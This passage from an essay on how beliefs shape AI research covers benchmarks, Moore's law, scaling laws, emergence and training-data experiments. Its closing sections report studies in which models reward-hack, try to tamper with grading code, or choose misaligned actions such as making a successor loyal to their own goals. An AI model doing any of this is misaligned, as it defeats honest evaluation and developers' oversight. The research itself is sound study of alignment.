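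The DARPA managers believed that a funder should be able to measure what it paid for. They acted on that belief decades before AlexNet, and they weren't trying to promote neural networks either. A funder who cared more about explanation would have designed different contests, and deep learning would have looked weaker in them. Yann LeCun, who designed the 1989 network, has compared rejecting methods that work because nobody can explain them to searching for lost keys under a street light. This is a good defence of accuracy as a goal. The results of an accuracy contest can also contradict expectations, as they did in 1987, but they can't show whether accuracy was the right thing to measure, which is still at issue in today's benchmark disputes.

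Something like the common task framework might have appeared even without DARPA. Some of the senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* thought benchmarks arose because the field had grown too large for everyone to know each other, so people needed another way to keep track of progress.

### Moore's law

The semiconductor industry openly planned to make a prediction, Moore's law, come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, looked for the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each one. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon but made a ruinous defect more likely, so the best number lay in between. Moore found that this number had been doubling every year. From a graph with five points, he projected 65,000 components by 1975, a forecast that Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, judges "quite accurate".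 The prediction could not have influenced the trend up to 1965.

Chip firms began to coordinate formally two decades later. The chapter *International Technology Roadmaps*, in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), describes workshops in 1987 and 1988 where about 20 planners from American chip firms set goals. Hundreds of scientists and engineers later contributed to a national roadmap, which listed feature widths of 0.5 micrometres for 1992, 0.35 for 1995, 0.25 for 1998 and 0.18 for 2001. Each step cuts the width by about 30 percent, which roughly halves a feature's area.

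A shared schedule was valuable because no firm could make a new generation of chips alone. The makers of materials and equipment had to start work years in advance, often without knowing what the others were doing. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) reports that Moore and his associates at Intel promoted the law for this reason and helped to establish the roadmaps. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody says that even chief executives felt locked in because they believed their competitors and collaborators were too. These firms behaved like Palacio-Vera's trackers, who do what they expect others to do. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that the law had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

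A firm that expected slower progress would presumably have ordered its equipment later, so the belief probably did affect the pace. The writer Kevin Kelly doubts that the belief mattered so much and thinks the trend was inherent in the materials. On his website, *The Technium*, he points to an older curve that correctly indicated when people would reach the Moon, when even optimists expected the landing decades later. If technologies follow smooth curves without anyone planning it, the chip roadmap may have recorded a trend more than it created one. Most likely, the roadmap mainly helped keep the trend regular, although nobody has measured by how much.

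The law's good record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction that people keep revising can hardly fail, unlike a roadmap with dates and sizes. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two. He expected the slowdown to be gradual, because he was counting on a new type of memory chip to keep density rising quickly for a few more years. Those chips failed because they were sensitive to natural background radiation, and growth slowed almost at once. Mollick concludes that "Moore's law" is a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed.

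The trend eventually slowed. For decades, smaller transistors had also used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. When it broke down, packing more transistors onto a chip meant more heat. New factories also became far more expensive with each generation. Chip firms still had a target and strong reasons to meet it. Their shared belief could help hundreds of suppliers meet the same target on the same date, but only while the target was physically possible and affordable.

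### The hardware lottery

Chips also affect which ideas in AI appear to work. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Training one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which a computer can split into many small calculations and do at the same time. The standard processors of the 1980s and 1990s were very slow at this because they worked through instructions one after another. Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, were much better. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

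Another explanation for the long neglect of neural networks is that they may have performed badly because the available computers were unsuited to them, regardless of what Minsky and Papert had written. This is not a case of performativity, since nobody developed graphics chips out of a belief in neural networks.

In the more recent part of Hooker's account, companies design chips specifically for neural networks because they expect to keep using these networks, and a new chip pays off only if it is used for more than about three years. This puts unusual network designs at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, an attempt to help image recognition cope with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised chips. A researcher who tried them on those chips could easily conclude that the idea was poor. Chips built on the belief that current networks will remain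 useful can therefore make that belief look better founded. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns of the same effect for the transformer, the design behind most language models. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing software for promising chips before they are widely available, which creates a market for them.

### What the records leave open

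Historical records are a good way to establish the order of events and people's motives. Widrow's papers show that he was already trying to train several layers in 1962, and Papert's essay confirms that he and Minsky had funding in mind. Memories are less dependable. At a memorial in 1971, a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until Congress required military research to serve military needs. Denicoff remembered the Navy providing $40,000 or $50,000 and nobody providing large sums. They may have been counting different projects.

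Documents can't show what would have happened if people had believed something else. Even with a large grant in 1965, Rosenblatt would have lacked fast chips and a way to train networks with several layers. Marshall Yovits, who had funded his work through the Navy, thought a large machine would have been pointless. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

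In Britain, an official review of AI in 1973 gave research related to neural networks as much attention as symbolic AI, and such research held up better in Europe than in the United States. Yet European groups did not produce practical deep networks in the 1970s, which suggests that missing methods and slow computers mattered more than American opinion. The comparison is weak, though, because the European groups were small and many of them were studying the brain rather than building machines.

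The historical record is also biased toward mistakes that were later corrected. Some researchers kept working on neural networks and eventually succeeded, which is how people know the field had undervalued the method. If the field dropped an equally good method and nobody went back to it, no later success would prompt anyone to look for the mistake.

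## Scaling and emergence: what happened when the measurements were redone

Researchers have rechecked two beliefs that guided how large language models were built. One was a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text, which new experiments overturned in about two years. The other was that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Using new measurements, researchers traced many, but not all, of the sudden jumps to how testers score answers.

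### The first rule for spending computation

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the computation C, as long as the other quantities weren't holding the model back:

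L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076, L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095, L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent, and multiplying the computation by ten cuts it by about 11 percent. Whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made very little difference.

A lab with a fixed budget still has to choose between size and text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and a bigger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. They concluded that the most efficient plan was to train a very large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with the usual practice of training almost to the end, they calculated,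 this would reach the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65 percent less computation. The best split of a growing budget was

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that a lab with ten times the budget should use 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the text. The paper said that "big models may be more important than big data."

OpenAI, where most of the team worked, acted on this within months. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the scaling analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. They didn't follow the rule exactly, however. For GPT-3's compute budget, the optimal size under the fitted formula was 300 billion parameters or more, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

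Other developers built similar models. The last row of the table lists the model that later showed the rule was wrong.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
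| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 |

The rule alone does not explain these numbers. Megatron-Turing NLG took about 2.7 times as much computation as GPT-3. The rule prescribes about 30 percent more text for that increase, but the model's developers used 10 percent less. Some of the later developers probably just copied GPT-3's figure of 300 billion tokens.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

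Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed a computing budget, trained models of several sizes within it and identified the size with the lowest loss. They repeated this with larger budgets to see how the best size grows. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, each roughly as the square root of the budget. With ten times the computation, a lab should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. The gap from the 2020 rule widens as budgets grow, and a thousandfold increase means 32 times the parameters under the 2022 rule, compared with 155 times under the earlier one.

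They then tested this on a full-sized model, Chinchilla. It used the same computing budget as DeepMind's Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. It was also cheaper to use, because smaller models cost less to run and adapt (*EfficientLLM*, 2025).

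Few comparisons in this field are as well controlled. The same lab used the same amount of computation for two designs, each based on a different belief about scaling, and the one based on the newer belief performed better.

### Where the error came from

Kaplan and colleagues had measured carefully, and no one convincingly explained why their exponent was so far off until 2024. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each training step. Engineers normally lower it towards the end of a run. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule therefore does worse than one trained on a short schedule from the start, so using the early part of long runs to stand in for short runs underestimates how well short runs perform. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan's team extrapolated from the early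 stages of training.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model has tables, called embeddings, that turn each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left these tables out of the count because doing so produced "significantly cleaner scaling laws". This hardly matters in a large model. A network with 48 layers of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion other parameters, and the tables add less than 6 percent. But a network with one layer of width 8 has 768 other parameters and about 410,000 in its tables. Leaving out the tables makes the smallest models look hundreds of times smaller than they are, so model size seems to grow much faster with the compute budget. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and Kaplan's way of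 counting, they got an exponent close to 0.73.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original result with real training runs, then removed the suspected causes one at a time. They found that the first team had left out the computation in the network's last layer, used too long a warm-up for small models, and not tuned the training settings to each model's size. The warm-up is the initial period when engineers gradually raise the learning rate, and in the 2020 experiments it lasted 3,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only 1 billion tokens, so a run of the right length would have ended before the warm-up did. This made small compute budgets seem to favour very small models trained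 for a long time, which again exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with compute. With all three causes corrected, the results matched Chinchilla's. Lowering the learning rate, the cause first suspected, turned out not to be essential.

The researchers had a sensible reason to leave embeddings out of their parameter counts, as Rubinstein did for dropping the first and last minutes of options trading. Both choices made the data fit a simple curve better. But leaving out the embeddings also changed the curve's slope, which led to a large error when labs extrapolated from a billion parameters to hundreds of billions.

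Chinchilla's published estimates also had problems. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports an attempt to replicate the third of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, using data partly reconstructed from their paper. The estimates fit those data poorly, and their margins of error were so narrow that achieving them would have required over 600,000 training runs. After a new fit, the third method agreed with the other two, so the advice to scale model size and training text equally still held.

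### Why two years of larger models did not expose the error

Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Chinchilla in 2022, labs built larger models, which mostly did better than the smaller ones before them. This seemed to support the rule, but it would have happened under either rule, because the loss falls as a model grows even if the amount of text stays the same. To tell the two rules apart, a lab had to train a smaller model on much more text for the same money, and none of the leading labs had done so. Every large model in the table before Chinchilla had fewer than two tokens per parameter.

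A moderate mistake in model size also wasted too little computation to attract attention. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.2 times larger than the ideal needed only 20 percent more computation to reach the same loss.

The 2020 paper did warn that its scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. The amount of training text it prescribed grew so slowly that, at some computing budget, the loss predicted from computation would be lower than that much text could allow. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and said that their laws must break down at or before that point. (A petaflop-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) They described the point as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher, which DeepMind announced less than two years later, used about 5,800 petaflop-days.

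This was effective performativity, because the rule changed what OpenAI built. For a while it was also Barnesian in a narrow sense, since the best available models did have many parameters and were trained on little text. But following the rule didn't make its exponent more accurate, and one properly designed experiment refuted it. Lock-in was weak because a single lab could afford the experiment and got a better model by running it.

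Developers no longer closely follow the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how developers now train small models on far more tokens than that, because a small model is cheap to serve to millions of users. They changed the ratio for commercial reasons, without any new theory about where abilities come from.

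### GPT-4.5 and the supposed wall

Chinchilla corrected the recipe for scaling but left intact the larger belief that more computation, used well, would keep producing better models. By early 2025 many people doubted this. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that the main companies were turning to reasoning instead. That February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It was very expensive to run, and in April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers in July and offered the cheaper GPT-4.1 instead.

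GPT-4.5's makers judged it largely by its loss. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking training runs, says the team saw pretraining as compression and preferred loss to task benchmarks. A set of notes called *GPT 4.5* quotes a speaker saying that test loss is predictable and that lower loss brings more intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". A scaling law supports the prediction about loss but not the claim that lower loss brings more intelligence, and it was GPT-4.5's intelligence that disappointed people.

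Later figures make it possible to check that step. In December 2026 Anthropic compared several models' pretraining losses with their scores on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

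OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason with reinforcement learning (RL), and their loss is practically the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Pretraining still worked in GPT-4.5, but RL was a better way to spend money at the time.

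Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster at around the time reasoning models arrived. An index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no such change. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the evidence for faster progress comes from tests that resemble what labs chose to train on, and the improvement, though real, may be narrower than an average across benchmarks suggests.

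### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own record of pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training a better compressor, or equivalently a better predictor, on a very large amount of data. He wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

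According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, GPT-4 40 percent and the third model 47 percent. These differences look small compared with the gains in capability that accompanied them.

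In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the trend in loss across 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

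So there was no permanent wall, but the belief in one may have helped create the flat stretch before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as an exception. A lab that expected little from pretraining and moved its money to RL would have produced a record like this, and could then have cited it as proof that pretraining was exhausted.

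The available evidence points more towards technical trouble. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI was still paying for larger pretraining runs. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity it already had. According to Techkoll, METR notes that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, although the two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. If pretraining had hit a limit that applied to everyone, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too.

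The record is weaker evidence for the scaling hypothesis than for the absence of a wall. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, but a scaling law relates loss to computation, and Raschka would like to see that plotted instead. Under a power law, if computation grows by the same factor each year, the loss falls by the same percentage, so the absolute fall should slowly shrink. If the exponent of 0.05 from 2020 applied to OpenAI's code, which nobody has shown, a fall from 0.90 to 0.878 would take about 1.6 times the computation, and a fall from 0.88 to 0.724 about 50 times. Few labs could multiply their hardware by 50 in a year, so better methods probably account for much of the larger fall. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 study, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations each, and in many cases far less. 机器之心's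 *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, treats this as a surprise to an industry that had assumed much larger runs.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

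METR also found no matching acceleration in two indices of capability, its own and Epoch AI's. According to Techkoll's summary, three METR researchers have suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and progress on that can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have gained from long outputs in the years when their loss was flat and from better prediction afterwards, so that their overall capability rose steadily. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the scores of o1 and o3.

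Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, is fairly cautious about loss as a measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he objects to relying on it as a limit. Pachocki proposes such a limit, under which labs would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In oaoage's summary, Kaplan objects that loss misses the gains from RL, that developers can shift the number by changing their training recipe or the test format, and that a limit would push them towards RL, which may be more dangerous. This would be a case of counterperformativity. Loss looks like a good limit because it has tracked ability, but labs that worked around the limit would weaken that connection.

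Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss leaves out what people most want to know, which is what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but that range doesn't identify what they will be. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

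### Jumps that depend on the scoring

The usual name and definition for such changes come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was two- and three-digit arithmetic, where GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then accuracy rose sharply.

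In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
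|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.15 with each row. The score for whole answers barely changes at first, then jumps from 0.11 to 0.60 in the last step. A small test exaggerates this effect. A model with a true score of 0.001 will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and so will appear to lack an ability that it has in a weak form.

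"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. It first rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by counting how many tokens would have to change to correct each one, instead of marking it right or wrong, and the jumps turned into smooth improvement. Using more test questions also showed that the smaller models did better than chance. The paper then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases involved one of two metrics: exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple choice grade, which gives a point only if the correct option gets the highest probability. Finally, it made image networks seem to develop abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

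The image experiment shows that a researcher who wanted to find emergence could manufacture it, but not that anyone did. Testers use all-or-nothing scoring mainly because it is easy to apply, and they used it long before anyone wrote about emergent abilities in language models. Most of the jumps on BIG-Bench therefore look like a side effect of this convention rather than a result of researchers' belief in emergence.

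### Jumps that remain

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. For someone who wants to use a model, or who fears that someone else will, the leap from 0.11 to 0.60 is real. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about predicting that leap, which need not surprise anyone who has been tracking the accuracy per token. Wei and colleagues had considered the same point in 2022. They showed that on some BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answers was already improving while accuracy remained near chance, but they did not think this explained every case.

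Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offered evidence that scoring isn't the whole explanation. They compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, and found that models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well. On several tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. (This number isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because the text and the tokens are different.) On the multiple-choice tests, the threshold remained when they used continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option.

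These results suggest defining emergence by loss instead of model size. That definition works for models that have only been pretrained, but the later comparison of GPT-4o with o3 limits its use, because RL produced a large difference in ability at almost the same loss.

Jumps can also occur in the loss itself. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found a short period early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve, when models quickly get better at using earlier text. At the same time, the models form induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Models with a single layer can't form induction heads and don't show the change.

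Kaplan and colleagues noted a "conspicuous lump" in their 2020 scaling curve at the transition from one-layer to two-layer networks, and it may have the same cause. They excluded the one-layer networks from the fit, which was reasonable for a law about large models, but it means the field's best-known smooth curve omits the only visible break they saw.

Part of the disagreement is over what "emergence" means. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, found that researchers define the term inconsistently. Under Wei and colleagues' basic definition, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, even if it improved gradually in between. Critics mostly attack the stronger claim that the change is abrupt and unpredictable. The evidence against that claim is good for tasks with long answers marked right or wrong, but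 much weaker for tasks where continuous measures also stay flat and then turn upward.

### Predicting a task score

The dispute mattered in practice because labs want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. If the jumps came from the scoring method, labs could predict a measure that changes smoothly with scale and convert that prediction into a score.

OpenAI was already using this approach before Schaeffer and colleagues published. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with no more than a thousandth. For the programming problems, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate on each problem instead of the rate itself. In the ten-token example, taking logarithms turns p¹⁰ into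 10 × log p, so a success rate that seems to jump becomes a quantity that changes gradually. The later argument over emergence helped to spread and explain this approach.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) turns the idea into a two-step procedure. The researchers train a "ladder" of small models and fit a curve that predicts the loss on a task's correct answers from model size and the amount of training text. A second curve converts that loss into accuracy. Training the small models took about 1 percent of the computation used for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of eight tasks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points.

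Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30. If the three wrong options get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the model picks the correct answer. If they get 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, it picks a wrong one. Even if a lab can forecast the 0.30 quite well, it also needs to forecast how the remaining 0.70 is divided on each question to predict the score.

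On the four tasks with larger errors, scores varied a lot even between copies of the same model saved a short time apart in training, so some of the apparent unpredictability of abilities is noise in the test. This gives developers a good reason to prefer steadier tests, but that preference could also lead to the kind of selection that flattened the line in Chicago. If a lab kept only the tests whose results it could forecast, its records would show abilities growing smoothly with scale, even if the discarded tests had shown a real jump.

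## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test whether a belief affected a model by training the model with and without the belief's influence and comparing the results. Several groups have done this with language models, studying two ways a belief can have an effect. A belief can enter a model as text, because language models learn from what people write, including what they write about AI. It can also guide researchers when they choose training data, a starting model or a test, even if the model never sees any text about the belief.

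### Warnings as training data

Developers call a model aligned if it acts as they intend, and misaligned if it does things like deceive its users or resist being shut down. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that writing about misaligned AI might help to produce it. The internet text used to train models includes both science fiction about treacherous machines and safety research about how real ones might scheme. When engineers tell a model to act as an AI assistant, it draws on what it has learned about how AIs behave, including from these texts. Turner called the effect self-fulfilling misalignment, and in Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he describes it as still "pretty hypothetical".

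If the effect is real, it is Barnesian performativity produced in an unusual way. A warning about AI could have this effect once someone publishes it and a lab collects it with the rest of its training data, even if the warning persuades nobody and changes nobody's plans.

There was already some evidence that descriptions of AI can change a model's behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues gave several of Anthropic's models extra training on invented documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. One set of documents described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other described it as never doing so, but neither contained examples of the behaviour. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to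 9.1 percent after training on the first set and fell to 3.5 percent after the second. In one smaller model, the first set didn't raise the rate, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, such as attempts to tamper with the code that graded the model's work. The training text was also unnaturally concentrated. Just before the test, each model was trained on roughly 90 to 150 million tokens about this one subject, three times over, whereas such text on the internet is scattered among everything else.

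### The same model with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested Turner's hypothesis from the beginning of training. They compared versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose training data differed in its content about AI. Each version was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then mid-trained on another 50 billion. For one version, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI or hostile non-human intelligences. They removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents and replaced them with more of the remaining text. For other versions, they left the web text unfiltered and added documents written by other language models, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents imitated news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots in which an AI faced a dangerous choice and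 acted either well or badly.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar material about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook on the subject. For each article question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. They generated none for the textbook questions, so results on those questions show whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the documents.

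The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows the result after post-training, with no instruction about how an AI should behave.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Misaligned AI added in mid-training only | 67 | 60 | 45 |
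| Aligned AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Aligned AI added in mid-training only | 6 | 4 | 24 |

Before post-training, text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Text about misaligned AI, spread throughout training, had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. But when the researchers added it only in mid-training, using about a tenth as much, the rate on the textbook questions rose from 40 to 60 percent. So whether this text affects the textbook questions depends on when the model is trained on it, and Tice and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for why. The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining even became better behaved early in mid-training, while it was still being trained on the same kind of text.

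A model that answered at random would make the misaligned choice 50 percent of the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The baseline's 45 percent is therefore closer to no preference than to a preference for misaligned choices, and we can learn little from the rise from 45 to 51 percent. The baseline also favoured one position more strongly than any other version did, which may explain part of its gap with the filtered model. The rates of 60 and 67 percent are much better evidence for the hypothesis, since a model can't reach them by guessing.

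The aligned documents may have worked simply because the model read thousands of accounts of an AI in situations like those in the test, all with the same kind of ending, and then had to choose an ending. The textbook questions reduce this worry without removing it, because they have the same format and cover many of the same dangers. More general stories with a kind and reliable AI character, including public-domain classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero an AI companion, were far less effective than documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that this is because most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation.

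Only the filtered model provides evidence about text that people had actually written. Its lower rates suggest that the internet's existing discussion of AI makes models somewhat worse, at least on this test. But the filter removed news, technical writing and films along with safety research, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the researchers' own warnings. Most of the effect may have come from science fiction and very little from the warnings, or the reverse.

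The models were also small and couldn't carry out long tasks, so the test measured which action a model picked from a list, not what it would do given the chance. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced graphics chip, so the team trained each version only once. This leaves some doubt about small differences between versions, but little about a fall from 45 to 9.

### Why later training matters so much

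Tice and colleagues gave every version the same post-training: about 2 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The version trained on aligned text kept most of its advantage. The version trained throughout on text about misaligned AI now made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, 27 percent compared with 35 percent. When both were instructed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the figures were 21 and 34 percent.

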